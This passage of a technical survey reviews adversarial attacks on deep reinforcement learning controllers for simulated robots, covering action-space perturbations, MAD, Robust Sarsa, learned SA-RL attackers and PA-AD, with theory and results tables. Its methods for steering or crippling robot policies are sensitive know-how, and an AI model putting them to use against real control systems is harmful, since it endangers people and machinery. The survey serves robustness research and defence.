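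Tessler and colleagues trained an agent and an adversary together, both as deterministic DDPG policies, with a critic that evaluated their combined behaviour. They set α to 0.1 and tuned the other settings on Hopper. On most of the MuJoCo tasks, both methods produced agents that did better than ordinary DDPG agents, even with no disturbance. The replacement method did worse on InvertedPendulum, possibly because the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn to balance the pole. The tests used random actions and altered body masses, and an agent that copes with random actions may still fail when an adversary chooses them.

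Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran that harder test in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*. Their attacker picks the torques with the lowest Q-value in an ℓ∞ ball around the agent's action. On Walker2d, the better of Tessler and colleagues' two methods kept a return of 2,389 under this attack, compared with 1,938 for an agent trained with TD3, a successor to DDPG. Without an attack, it earned only 2,616, compared with TD3's 3,953. On Ant, it did worse than TD3 both without an attack (705 vs. 5,548) and under attack (184 vs. 3,435). These figures contradict the claim that training against an adversary improves ordinary performance, but they come from the developers of a competing method. Tessler and colleagues built their methods on DDPG, so if Nie and colleagues kept that version, the older algorithm probably explains some of the gap.

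### Spending a budget at each step or over several

*Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Xian Yeow Lee and four co-authors, studies norm-bounded changes to the action from the attacker's side. The attacker can read and alter the action commands, has access to the victim's network, and can run the training environment as a simulator.

The myopic version solves a separate problem at each time step t:

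minimise R(s_t, a_t + δ_t) + R(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) + … + R(s_T, a_T), subject to ‖δ_t‖_p ≤ b.

Here b is the budget for one step, and the policy chooses all later actions without interference. The attacker can't compute this sum directly, so the method uses the victim's network as a stand-in. If the victim has a Q-function, the attacker lowers Q. For a PPO agent, the attacker lowers the probability density of the action, assuming that the agent's likely actions are its good ones.

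For PPO, this is a weak substitute. As with observation attacks, lowering the density only moves the torques further from the mean in whichever direction they already deviated by chance, whether or not that does harm.

After one or more gradient steps, the attacker projects δ back onto the ball. Suppose the gradient steps give changes of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three torques, and b is 0.5.

- The ℓ2 projection shrinks all three in proportion, to about 0.44, 0.22 and 0.07.
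- The ℓ1 projection subtracts the same amount from each and stops at zero. Subtracting 0.2 gives 0.4, 0.1 and 0, which add up to 0.5.

An ℓ1 limit therefore concentrates the attack on a few motors, and an ℓ2 limit spreads it over all of them.

The look-ahead version gives the attacker one budget B for a window of H steps. (Later work sets similar limits on observation attacks over a whole episode.) The constraint is a mixed norm, in which one norm measures the perturbation at each step and another measures the resulting list of sizes. At every step, the attacker does the following:

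1. Run a copy of the victim in a copy of the environment to the end of the window, and compute a perturbation for each simulated step.
2. Project the list of their sizes onto a ball of radius B, which gives each step its own allowance.
3. Shrink each perturbation to its allowance.
4. Apply the first one to the real action, subtract its size from B, shorten the window by one step and plan again.

The ℓ1 and ℓ2 projections now affect the timing of perturbations in the same way they affected the choice of motors. In the published pseudocode, the simulated victim takes its own unperturbed actions. The plan therefore determines when to use the budget, but not how one perturbation could set up the next. Weng and colleagues' planning attack, which can also alter actions, does plan for this.

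The tests covered PPO agents on Lunar Lander, Bipedal Walker, Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker, with ten episodes per attack in each setting. To compare the myopic and look-ahead attacks, the experimenters set b = B/H so that both had the same total budget. On Lunar Lander with H = 5 and B = 3, only the look-ahead attack lowered the reward. At B = 5, the myopic attack had a visible effect and the look-ahead attack had a severe one. The look-ahead attack's advantage shrank at higher budgets, as both attacks approached the most damage they could do. The look-ahead attack was generally stronger on the other tasks too.

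These perturbations can be large. With B = 4 and H = 5 on Walker, the myopic attacker can change the action by 0.8 at every step. The look-ahead attacker can in principle use all 4 in a single step, which is twice the full range of any single torque. Some of its advantage could therefore come from larger individual perturbations instead of better timing.

Spreading the budget over time with the ℓ2 projection did more damage than concentrating it with ℓ1, which counts against that explanation. Under ℓ1, the attack on the lander tended to cut the vertical thrusters in bursts, and the agent could sometimes fire them again in time to avoid a crash. Under ℓ2, the attack hardly ever stopped, so the agent had no chance to recover.

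The attack also showed which motors mattered. It used most of its budget on the lander's up-and-down thrust. In one episode, the lander touched down, rose again and hovered, wasting fuel until the episode ended. On Bipedal Walker with a value-based agent, the attack mostly targeted the left hip.

Nie and colleagues provide a cleaner test of looking ahead, because their two attackers have the same ball at every step. One of them minimises an ordinary Q, which assumes that nobody will interfere later. The other minimises a critic that expects further attacks. For a deterministic policy, that critic satisfies

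Q_adv(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ min Q_adv(s', π(s') + δ) ], with the minimum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Nie and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying this equation converges to the victim's true value against the strongest attacker. In practice, they fit a network to it and search for δ with PGD. They then attacked ordinary PPO agents, with these average returns:

| Attack on the action | Walker2d | Ant | Hopper |
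|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,324 | 2,964 | 3,180 |
| Random, within the ball | 4,283 | 2,429 | 2,916 |
| Random corner of the ball | 3,992 | 1,876 | 2,713 |
| Lowest ordinary Q | 2,511 | 540 | 1,551 |
| Lowest Q_adv | 1,319 | −114 | 1,473 |

An attacker that anticipates its later attacks leaves roughly half as much return on Walker2d as one that does not. On Hopper there is almost no difference, well within the margin of error. Random perturbations do little harm on Walker2d even at the corners of the norm ball, so a robot that tolerates motor noise may still be easy to attack.

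### Learning a targeted attack from queries

All of these attackers need the victim's network or a critic trained for it. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, dropped that requirement. Their attacker needs a working copy of the victim and its environment, or a substitute for them, and can observe what goes in and what comes out but not the weights. The aim also differs from that of lowering the reward. The victim is a small simulated robot that drives to a goal, and the attacker wants it to drive to a different place. (The target is a location, and the attacker has no particular action in mind at any step.)

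The victim no longer learns, so it behaves like part of the environment, and the attacker can train a second policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the perturbation δ as its action. At each step, the attacking policy receives the victim's observation s and action a, and a measure of the distance to the attacker's goal. Its reward is the progress towards that goal, minus 1 if the robot is at its proper goal. Lee and colleagues trained victims and attackers with PPO for five million steps each, using five random seeds. They also trained attackers that did not receive s.

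The table gives the average number of times the robot reached each goal in a 1,000-step episode. The two goals were at least 0.5 apart, and a new pair appeared each time the robot reached one.

| Robot | Attacker receives s | Attacker's goal reached | Proper goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, which moves and turns directly | Yes | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Point | No | 11.1 | 0.8 |
| Car, with two driven wheels | Yes | 1.5 | 3.6 |
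| Car | No | 5.5 | 4.7 |

Surprisingly, the attackers with less information did better. Lee and colleagues suggest that the victim's actions already contain enough information and that the extra inputs made learning harder. That seems plausible, since an attacker who receives s could in principle ignore it, and the difference lay partly in how often training succeeded. On the Point robot, it succeeded for four of five seeds without s and two of five with it. For the Car robot, the variation between runs was as large as the average. Their stated optimisation problem has no norm limit on δ, so the experiment shows that an attacker can learn to steer the robot from queries, but not how small a perturbation would be enough.

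To find out why some victims resisted, they trained 15 more pairs of victim and attacker for the Car robot. Victims that often used the extreme actions −1 and 1 were harder to steer. One likely reason is that an attacker can move an extreme action in only one direction. However, deliberately building such a policy would wear out real machinery, because the policy constantly switches between full power in one direction and the other.

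Lee and colleagues also tried to harden the victims by training them under attack. This failed when the victim started from scratch, whether the attacker was already trained or learning alongside it. Fine-tuning a trained victim against a trained attacker worked better. With the goals at least 0.5 apart, successful attacks per episode fell from 10.8 to 6.0. However, the hardened victims reached their proper goal less often without an attack, 9.4 times instead of 11.5.

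### The action ball and the reachable action set

Except where the motors' limits cut it off, the action ball has the same convex shape in every state and for every policy, so the attacker only has to clip or rescale δ to stay inside it. The set of actions an observation attack can reach depends on how sensitive the policy is near s. This set may be wide in one direction and narrow in another, and the attacker can explore it only by running the network.

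Suppose that, in some state, an attacker who falsifies observations within budget can raise or lower the hip and knee torques together by up to 0.4, but can move them in opposite directions by no more than 0.01. An attacker who changes the action directly, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, can move each torque independently by up to 0.1 in either direction. If the robot falls when the torques move in opposite directions by more than 0.05 each, only the second attacker can make it fall. If it falls when both torques rise by more than 0.2, only the first can. Neither attacker can produce every action the other can, so a policy that survives one attack may still fail under the other.

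Suppose the policy's sensitivity has a known limit L, so that a change of size ε in the observation never moves the action by more than Lε. An agent that withstands all action attacks of size Lε then also withstands all observation attacks of size ε. But this requirement may be too strict. With L = 20 and ε = 0.05, the agent would have to tolerate an action budget of 1, which is half the range of each torque.

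Making the policy less sensitive shrinks the reachable set but leaves the action ball unchanged. At the extreme, a policy that always outputs the same torques is immune to false observations but cannot resist an action attack. Lee and colleagues point out that the victim of an action attack, unlike the victim of an observation attack, still receives correct observations and can use them to correct the disturbance at the next step. A policy that responds weakly to its observations also corrects weakly, so a defence against false observations could make action attacks more harmful.

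On the Car robots, policies that favoured extreme actions resisted action attacks, whereas earlier work that Lee and colleagues cite found that smooth policies resist observation attacks better. A policy that switches between −1 and 1 is not smooth, because near a switching point a tiny error in the observation can reverse the motor. Sun and colleagues warn that an agent robust to observation attacks may still fail under an action attack. They suggest training against changes to the policy as a whole, which would cover both kinds of attack.

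Later experiments have tested both kinds of disturbance, but they don't settle how far robustness to one carries over to the other. Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, found that agents coped better with disturbances to their actions than with disturbances to their observations or to the physics. They injected disturbances systematically instead of searching for the worst one, and the ranking depends on what size of sensor disturbance is treated as equivalent to a given motor disturbance. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, trained agents against learned attackers and tested them on five MuJoCo tasks under attacks on the observation, on the action and on both. They report better robustness than earlier methods,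 but they used different methods for comparison with each type of attack, so the results don't show how an agent trained against false observations would cope with altered torques. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a collection of test tasks, would make that fairly easy to test, because users can disturb the observation, the action and the environment separately or in combination.

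## Furthest action, lowest value and learned perturbations, 2020 to 2021

By 2020, researchers had several ways of falsifying a robot's observations, but no agreed definition of the worst an attacker could do within a given budget. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a robot survived an attack because it was robust or because the attack was weak. Zhang and colleagues supplied a definition that year, along with two practical attacks for continuous actions. One pushes the policy's action as far as possible from the original, and the other pushes it toward the action with the lowest predicted return. Both handle each time step separately. A third approach trains the attacker by reinforcement learning, so that it can plan for the whole episode.

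### Defining the worst attack

Reinforcement learning theory describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward R(s,a,s'), a discount factor γ, and the probability p(s'|s,a) of each next state given the current state and action. Zhang and colleagues define a state-adversarial Markov decision process by adding a set B(s) of observations that the attacker may show the policy when the true state is s. B(s) can be any set of states, and in their experiments it is the perturbation ball. The attacker is a function ν that assigns one member of B(s) to each state s, so its choice cannot depend on what happened earlier in the episode.

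For a fixed policy and a fixed attacker, the theory needs nothing new, because together they amount to a single policy π(a|ν(s)). The more interesting case is a fixed policy against the strongest attacker. Let Ṽ(s) be the expected return from s in that case. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a|ŝ) Σ_s' p(s'|s,a) [R(s,a,s') + γ Ṽ(s')].

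The false observation ŝ appears only in π(a|ŝ), while the reward and the next state depend on the true state s. Ṽ also appears on the right-hand side, so the value of the next state accounts for further attacks, which an ordinary critic's Q(s,a) leaves out. For a deterministic policy, the sum over actions reduces to one term, and the attacker must find the action in the reachable set with the lowest long-term value under continued attack.

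One can solve the equation by starting with any guess for Ṽ, computing the right-hand side, using the result as the next guess and repeating. Zhang and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, about 460 rounds are enough to cut the error to a hundredth of its original size. However, each round has to go through every state and every permitted false observation. This is easy on a small grid but impossible for Walker2d, a robot with 17 real-valued readings, so there the equation defines the worst case but gives no practical way to compute it.

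A three-state example in their paper shows how much an attacker can achieve. In each state the agent can stay or move on to the next. It earns 1 for moving out of state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. With γ = 0.99, the best policy moves out of state 1 and stays in states 2 and 3, which gives it a value of 100 from any starting state. The attacker in this example can make any state look like any other. It shows state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when the agent is in state 2 or 3, so the policy always chooses the wrong action and its value falls to 0. A policy that ignores its observations and chooses between the two actions with equal probability has a value of 50 from every state, with or without the attack.

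The example also proves two results that would be false without an attacker. No deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin toss from every state, and no memoryless policy is best from every state. Always staying is the only way to get 100 from states 2 and 3, but it earns 0 from state 1, where the coin toss earns 50. (These results concern the defender's choice of policy. Once the policy is fixed, a strongest attacker does exist.)

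### A limit on the loss

Zhang and colleagues also prove that an attacker can't do much harm if no permitted observation changes the policy's action probabilities by much. Let V(s) be the policy's value without an attack, and τ the largest total variation distance between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ), over all states s and all ŝ in B(s). Then, for every state,

V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ ατ, with α = 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] r_max,

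where r_max is the largest absolute reward.

Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, prove a similar limit with a short argument. Let D be the largest difference the attack makes to the value of any state, and ‖V‖ the largest absolute value of any state without an attack. At a single step, changing the action probabilities by τ changes the expected reward by at most 2τr_max and the expected value of the next state by at most 2τ‖V‖. Because the attack continues, the next state may itself be worth up to D less. Therefore

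D ≤ 2τ (r_max + γ‖V‖) + γD, which gives D ≤ 2τ (r_max + γ‖V‖) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, α is 19,802 times the largest reward. Russo and Proutiere's factor is at most 20,000 times the largest reward, and smaller if the policy's values are well below the maximum possible. Both make the limit very loose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so the theorem is informative only when τ is below about 0.005, meaning that no false observation in any state changes the probability of any set of actions by more than half a percentage point. A single state where the policy is more sensitive than this makes the limit useless, even if the robot hardly ever enters that state.

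Total variation distance is hard to compute for most distributions, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with the KL divergence, using a standard result called Pinsker's inequality:

D_TV ≤ √(½ D_KL).

For two normal distributions over n torques, with means μ(s) and μ(ŝ) and covariances Σ_s and Σ_ŝ, the KL divergence is

½ [ log(|Σ_ŝ|/|Σ_s|) + tr(Σ_ŝ⁻¹Σ_s) + (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ_ŝ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)) − n ].

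In a PPO agent whose covariance doesn't depend on the observation, Σ_ŝ and Σ_s are the same matrix Σ. The ratio of determinants is then 1, so its logarithm is 0. Σ⁻¹Σ is the identity matrix, so its trace is n, which cancels the −n at the end. Only the third term remains, which gives half the squared distance between the means, weighted by Σ⁻¹, as in the discussion of Gaussian policies.

If every torque has noise of standard deviation σ and the mean moves a distance d, the KL divergence is d²/(2σ²), so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance is at most d/(2σ). For small shifts the exact distance is about 0.4d/σ. Zhang and colleagues print a constant twice as large, about 0.8, because their proof omits the factor of ½ in the usual definition. Taken literally, that constant would violate Pinsker's inequality. With σ = 0.1, the theorem is uninformative once an attacker can move the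 mean torques by roughly 0.001.

So the theorem doesn't give a useful number for a typical robot, but it does give a reason to train policies whose output changes little within the ball. Several defences covered in a later section rely on it. The robot is safe if its action distribution can't change much, but a large change isn't necessarily harmful.

### The furthest action

The maximal action difference (MAD) attack requires no critic and is based on the assumption that large changes in the action are usually harmful. Zhang and colleagues choose the observation in the ball that maximises the KL divergence between the policy's outputs for the original and attacked observations. With a fixed covariance, this means maximising the weighted squared distance between the means. For a deterministic DDPG policy, they set the covariance Σ to the identity matrix, so the attack maximises the ordinary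 squared distance between the two actions.

Weighting by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to torques to which the policy adds little noise. This may be sensible if training reduced the noise where precision matters, but training is not guaranteed to do so.

The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the false observation is

P(ŝ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)),

where P(ŝ) is the matrix of rates at which the mean torques change with the readings. At ŝ = s the last factor is zero, so the whole gradient is zero, whatever the policy, and a plain gradient search cannot start there.

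Zhang and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise to the gradient at every step. Under an ℓ∞ limit, they take the sign of the noisy gradient and move each reading by a fixed amount in that direction. The gradient is zero at the first step, so the noise alone determines the direction. Afterwards the gradient is generally non-zero, and the remaining noise can help the search escape a shallow local maximum, though the search may still miss the furthest action in the reachable set.

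The random start also affects which way MAD perturbs the observation. Near the true observation, the squared distance is approximately δᵀPᵀΣ⁻¹Pδ for a perturbation δ, and −δ gives the same value. One of the two may lower the predicted return while the other raises it, as in the earlier example with a hip and a knee torque. MAD's objective does not distinguish between them, so the result depends on the noise in the search.

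This is less of a problem when the victim is well trained. If the original action is the best one available, moving it in either direction does some harm, though one direction may do much more than the other.

### Why the victim's critic can mislead the attacker

The attacker can instead minimise a critic's estimate of Q(s, π(ŝ)), as Pattanaik and colleagues proposed. Zhang and colleagues corrected the gradient so that the critic always receives the true state, and found that this made the attack more successful. They still objected to using the critic from the victim's own training, because if it is inaccurate or changes erratically between nearby actions, its gradient may point the attacker in a useless direction. The tester may then conclude that the policy is robust when the attack failed only because of the critic.

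In one of their tests, InvertedPendulum, a DDPG agent balances a pole on a cart and can earn a return of at most 1,000. An attack based on the agent's own critic left the return at 1,000, but an attack with the same budget based on a separately trained critic reduced it to 92.

For PPO agents, which have no Q-function, Zhang and colleagues minimised the state value V(ŝ), as the FGSM attacks described earlier did. On Walker2d this reduced the return only from 4,620 to 4,589, a smaller drop than random noise caused, so the failure of such an attack is weak evidence that the victim is robust.

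### Robust Sarsa

Sarsa is an older algorithm that learns Q from records of a state, an action, a reward, the next state and the next action. Because the victim's policy no longer changes, an attacker can watch it act and use Sarsa to fit a new critic to its behaviour.

This critic is a neural network too, so it has adversarial examples of its own. When the attacker searches for an action with a low Q, the search tends to find actions whose value the critic underestimates. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a penalty for rapid changes in Q. For a batch of recorded transitions i, Robust Sarsa minimises

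Σᵢ [rᵢ + γQ(sᵢ', aᵢ') − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ)]² + λ Σᵢ max over â in B(aᵢ) of [Q(sᵢ, â) − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ)]².

The first sum is Sarsa's ordinary loss, which is small when the estimated value of each action agrees with the reward that followed plus the discounted estimate for the next step. The second sum measures how much Q can change when the action changes slightly, and the constant λ sets its weight. B(aᵢ) is a small ball around the recorded action, for example an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.05 for actions scaled from 0 to 1. This ball is used only to train the critic and is separate from the budget on observations.

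Computing the maximum exactly would require another hard search, so Zhang and colleagues use an upper bound from a convex relaxation, which encloses all possible outputs of a network in a simpler set. They increase the radius gradually from zero during training. Once the critic is trained, the attacker uses gradient steps to find the observation ŝ that minimises Q(s, π(ŝ)).

The penalty makes the critic change gradually with the action, so it smooths out the sharp drops in value found in some real tasks, where a slightly different torque makes the robot fall. With a very large λ, Q would hardly depend on the action and its gradient would be useless. Zhang and colleagues train critics with several values of λ and keep the one that yields the strongest attack.

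The penalty usually strengthened the attack, sometimes a great deal. Against PPO agents, it lowered the return under attack from 2,757 to 779 on Hopper and from 2,225 to 914 on Walker2d. But on Humanoid the unpenalised critic gave the stronger attack, with a return of 716 compared with 1,036. Against the DDPG agent on InvertedPendulum, the attack had no effect without the penalty, leaving the return at 1,000, but reduced it to 92 with the penalty. On Walker2d, the penalty made almost no difference to the DDPG agent's return (951 without it and 959 with it).

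The method also works for attacks on the action. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can fit the critic just by observing the robot and its environment, then search a norm ball around each action for the one with the lowest Q-value, without access to the policy network.

### What the attacks did to ordinary agents

The table gives average returns over 50 episodes for agents without a defence. The last column shows returns under an attack that minimises a weighted sum of the Robust Sarsa and MAD objectives. The ℓ∞ budgets are 0.05 for Walker2d, 0.075 for Hopper and Humanoid, 0.2 for Ant, 0.3 for InvertedPendulum and 1.5 for Reacher.

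| Victim and task | No attack | Random noise | Victim's critic | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 | 734 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 | 927 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 | 884 |
| DDPG, Ant | 1,487 | 1,473 | 187 | 180 | 336 | 142 |
| DDPG, Hopper | 3,302 | 3,086 | 2,504 | 2,745 | 606 | 2,056 |
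| DDPG, Walker2d | 1,870 | 1,828 | 1,301 | 1,564 | 959 | 790 |
| DDPG, InvertedPendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 92 | 1,000 |
| DDPG, Reacher | −4.4 | −8.7 | −24.4 | −27.7 | −21.7 | −27.9 |

On Walker2d with PPO, MAD did no more harm than random noise, while Robust Sarsa removed four-fifths of the return. Both attacks perturbed the same policy within the same ball, so the difference comes from which reachable actions they aimed for, or from how well each search worked. On Humanoid, the two were almost equally effective. On Ant and Reacher, MAD was stronger, which suggests that Robust Sarsa's critic was not very accurate there.

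The combined attack was often the strongest, but it failed completely on InvertedPendulum and was much weaker than Robust Sarsa alone on Hopper with DDPG. Zhang and colleagues tried several weights and kept the best result, so even a tuned mixture can miss an attack that one of its components would have found alone.

No column has the lowest return in every row, so a tester has to run several attacks and take the lowest return. That figure is only an upper limit on the return against the strongest attacker, because another perturbation might reduce the return further.

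Returns also varied widely around these averages. On Walker2d with DDPG, the standard deviation between episodes was about 1,000 for both Robust Sarsa and the combined attack, so the difference between 959 and 790 may well be due to chance. For each DDPG entry, Zhang and colleagues trained 11 agents and reported the one with the median return under the strongest attack, which protects against cherry-picking but doesn't show how much results varied between training runs.

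### Training the attacker

MAD and Robust Sarsa choose a perturbation for the present step alone. To find the strongest attack over a whole episode, the attacker can learn by trial and error, as Lee and colleagues' attacker did with changes to the action. Russo and Proutiere set out this approach for observations in 2019. The attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process, with the following parts:

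- The state is the true state s.
- The attacker's action is a false observation ŝ in the perturbation ball.
- The next state is s' with probability Σ_a π(a|ŝ) p(s'|s,a), which combines the victim's response with the physics.
- The attacker's reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed.

Every attack that depends only on the current state is a policy for this process, and its return is minus the victim's return, so a policy with the highest return is a strongest attack. Standard theory guarantees that, under mild conditions, some deterministic policy achieves the highest return. Zhang and colleagues prove the same equivalence in their 2020 paper, using a large penalty to keep the attacker inside the ball.

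Russo and Proutiere also derive what a step-by-step attacker gets wrong. For a deterministic victim and an attack χ, the attacker's own Q-value is

Q_χ(s, ŝ) = −Q_{π∘χ}(s, π(ŝ)),

where π∘χ is the victim's policy under attack. The attacker should thus rank torques with the Q-function of the attacked policy, whereas a method such as Robust Sarsa uses that of the undisturbed one. Nie and colleagues' critic for action attacks corrects the same error.

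A 6-by-6 grid illustrates the difference. The agent has to reach one of two corners in as few steps as possible. The grid is small enough to try every permitted false observation, so a greedy attacker can find the exact minimum of the undisturbed Q at each step. The greedy attack still did less damage than the one that solves the full problem. Since the search was exhaustive, poor gradients can't explain the gap.

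Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, applied the idea to simulated robots. (All four had worked on the 2020 paper, and others usually call this attack SA-RL.) They represent the attacker by a neural network and train it as follows:

1. The attacker's network receives the true state s and outputs a perturbation Δ.
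2. The attacker adds Δ to s and clips the result to the perturbation ball.
3. The victim computes its action from the false observation, and the simulator moves the robot.
4. The attacker records the victim's reward with its sign reversed.
5. After a batch of such steps, PPO updates the attacker's network, and the process repeats.

None of these steps requires the victim's weights or gradients, because the attacker learns from the rewards which perturbations do harm. The attacker does need the true state and the reward at every step, and a great deal of training against the victim or a copy of it. This is realistic for someone who has a simulator and can run the trained policy but not inspect it. An outsider who encounters the robot only once would have to train the attack elsewhere, and it might not transfer. Russo and Proutiere trained each attack against one policy, tested it on three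 policies for the same task, and saw no real difference in the damage.

A learned attack can also expose weaknesses that do not come from neural networks. In another grid example, the 2021 paper gives the victim an exact table of the best moves. The attacker reports a neighbouring cell instead of the true one, which still makes the victim run into a trap repeatedly and never reach its goal.

### Why many readings make learning hard

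The attacker has to output one number for every reading, which means 17 numbers for Walker2d, 111 for Ant and 7,056 for a single 84-by-84 image from Pong. It therefore cannot use algorithms such as DQN that need a separate output for each possible action. Even if the attacker considered only the corners of the ball, where every reading is moved fully up or fully down, it would have 131,072 possible actions for Walker2d and about 2.6 × 10³³ for Ant.

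Russo and Proutiere also ruled out algorithms that keep a probability distribution over the attacker's actions. They used DDPG, whose policy outputs one perturbation directly, and added a final layer that scales it back into the allowed norm ball. Their objection to distributions was too strong, since the 2021 attackers sampled perturbations from a distribution and learned with PPO, even on Ant.

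Exploration is the harder problem, because a learner without gradients from the victim has to try random variations and see which ones lower the return. If a torque responds to each of n readings at the same rate m, a perturbation with all signs chosen correctly moves it by mnε, while one with random signs typically moves it by only about mε√n. The best perturbation therefore has about √n times the effect of a random one, which is 4 times for 17 readings, 11 times for 111 and 84 times for the Pong image. Early in training, the attacker sees only weak effects, and it receives one reward for the whole perturbation, which does not show which readings mattered. An attacker with the victim's weights can get the effect of every reading from a single gradient.

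Russo and Proutiere used such gradients to guide the attacker's exploration in the discrete-action version of Mountain Car. The victim's average return was −103 without an attack and −135 under a gradient attack. An attacker trained with random exploration lowered it to −163, and one that sometimes explored along the victim's gradient lowered it to −174. They caution that the improvement depends heavily on the settings.

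If the victim is deterministic, the equation for Q_χ allows the attacker's critic to take the victim's torques as input instead of the false observation. For Walker2d, six numbers replace 17. The attacker must then differentiate through the victim's network to turn a preferred change in torque into a change in observation. This requires knowing the network, so this version is no longer a black-box attack.

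For Pong, they simplified the problem by hand. They described each image with four numbers giving the positions of the ball and the two bats, and let the attacker move one object by one pixel. With so few options, DQN was enough, and after 500 training episodes the victim's score had fallen from the maximum to nearly −20. This simplification only works if someone knows which few features matter. Sun and colleagues later found a more general method, in which the attacker learns a direction for the victim's action instead of a full perturbation. The next section describes that method and compares its results with those of the attacks in this section.

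### How much stronger the learned attacks were

Russo and Proutiere also tested attacks on DDPG agents with continuous actions in Mountain Car and Lunar Lander. Their learned attacks did more damage than the gradient attack, which had almost no effect at the budgets they tried. The damage was still modest in continuous Mountain Car, where the learned attack reduced performance by 13% with a budget of 0.07, compared with 30% in the discrete-action version. On Lunar Lander, a major loss required a budget of at least 0.1, perhaps because some of the observations were not normalised.

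They attribute the difference to smoothness, arguing that DDPG produces policies whose actions change gradually with the observation. That fits their theorem, but the victims with discrete actions were trained with DQN and its variants, so the training algorithm and the task changed along with the type of action. The comparison can't separate the effects of these three changes. It also doesn't show that continuous policies are safe in general, and the 2021 experiments on robots show that they aren't.

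There, Zhang and colleagues attacked PPO agents on four tasks. They trained 21 agents for each task and kept the one with median robustness against the older attacks. The comparison includes "snooping", an earlier black-box attack that trains an imitation of the victim, runs MAD on the imitation and gives the resulting observations to the victim. Each entry is an average over 50 episodes.

| Task | ℓ∞ budget | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Snooping | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker |
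|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 2,234 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 2,786 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 3,668 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 1,637 | 489 | −660 |

The learned attacker did the most damage on every task. On Ant and HalfCheetah, Robust Sarsa made the robots stop, which leaves a small positive return, whereas the learned attacker made them travel backwards. To do that, it has to keep the robot moving in a coordinated way over many steps, which is hard to achieve by picking the torque that looks worst at each step.

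On Hopper and Walker2d the advantage is smaller and less certain. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 attackers with different settings against each victim and reported the strongest, whereas for Robust Sarsa they chose the strongest of 30 critics. The lowest of many noisy averages also tends to be lower than that attacker's true average. For the learned attacker on Walker2d, the standard deviation between episodes was 516, so the average over 50 episodes has a standard error of about 73. The difference of 250 from Robust Sarsa is larger than that, but part of it could come from the more extensive search.

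The learned attacker was also more effective than Robust Sarsa against agents that Zhang and colleagues had trained to resist observation attacks. On Ant, Robust Sarsa reduced one such agent's return to 3,412, while the learned attacker reduced it to 2,511. A developer who had stopped testing after Robust Sarsa would have overestimated the agent's worst-case return by at least 900.

Zhang and colleagues rightly put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing these trained networks. Robust Sarsa did more damage than the best learned attacker on five of the study's 28 agents, which include agents with defences. A truly optimal attacker would do at least as much damage as any other attack with the same budget, so training had not reached the optimum in those five cases. One Walker2d agent kept a return of 3,663 against the learned attacker but only 3,239 against Robust Sarsa.

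Four of those five victims used an LSTM, a type of network that remembers earlier observations. The proof of optimality assumes that the victim's response depends only on the current observation. If the victim has a memory, the same false observation can produce different torques at different times, and the attacker would need to know the contents of that memory to choose the best false observation. Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker an LSTM too, which lets it track the history but doesn't restore the guarantee.

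## Steering a deterministic policy towards a target action, from 2021

SA-RL, the learned attacker of Zhang and colleagues, must output one number for every sensor reading, and most of the perturbations it tries early in training have little effect. At the ICLR conference in 2022, Sun and colleagues presented Policy Adversarial Actor Director (PA-AD), which reduces this problem for attackers who have the victim's weights. In PA-AD, reinforcement learning only decides which action the victim should take next, and a gradient search then looks for a false observation that produces that action.

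### The director and the actor

PA-AD has two parts, a director and an actor. The director is a neural network that receives the true state s and outputs a target action â, which for Walker2d is a list of six torques. The actor is a procedure that searches the perturbation ball around s for the false observation ŝ that brings the victim's action closest to â. It has no weights to train and is unrelated to the "actor" in actor-critic training. Training follows the same loop as SA-RL's, except that the director and actor together produce ŝ.

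The director gets reward only for reducing the victim's reward, not for hitting the target. If a target cannot be reached, the director still learns from what the victim did instead.

The director's output is much shorter than a full perturbation. It has 6 numbers instead of 17 for Walker2d, and 8 instead of 111 for Ant. For Pong, it is a choice among six actions instead of 28,224 pixel changes.

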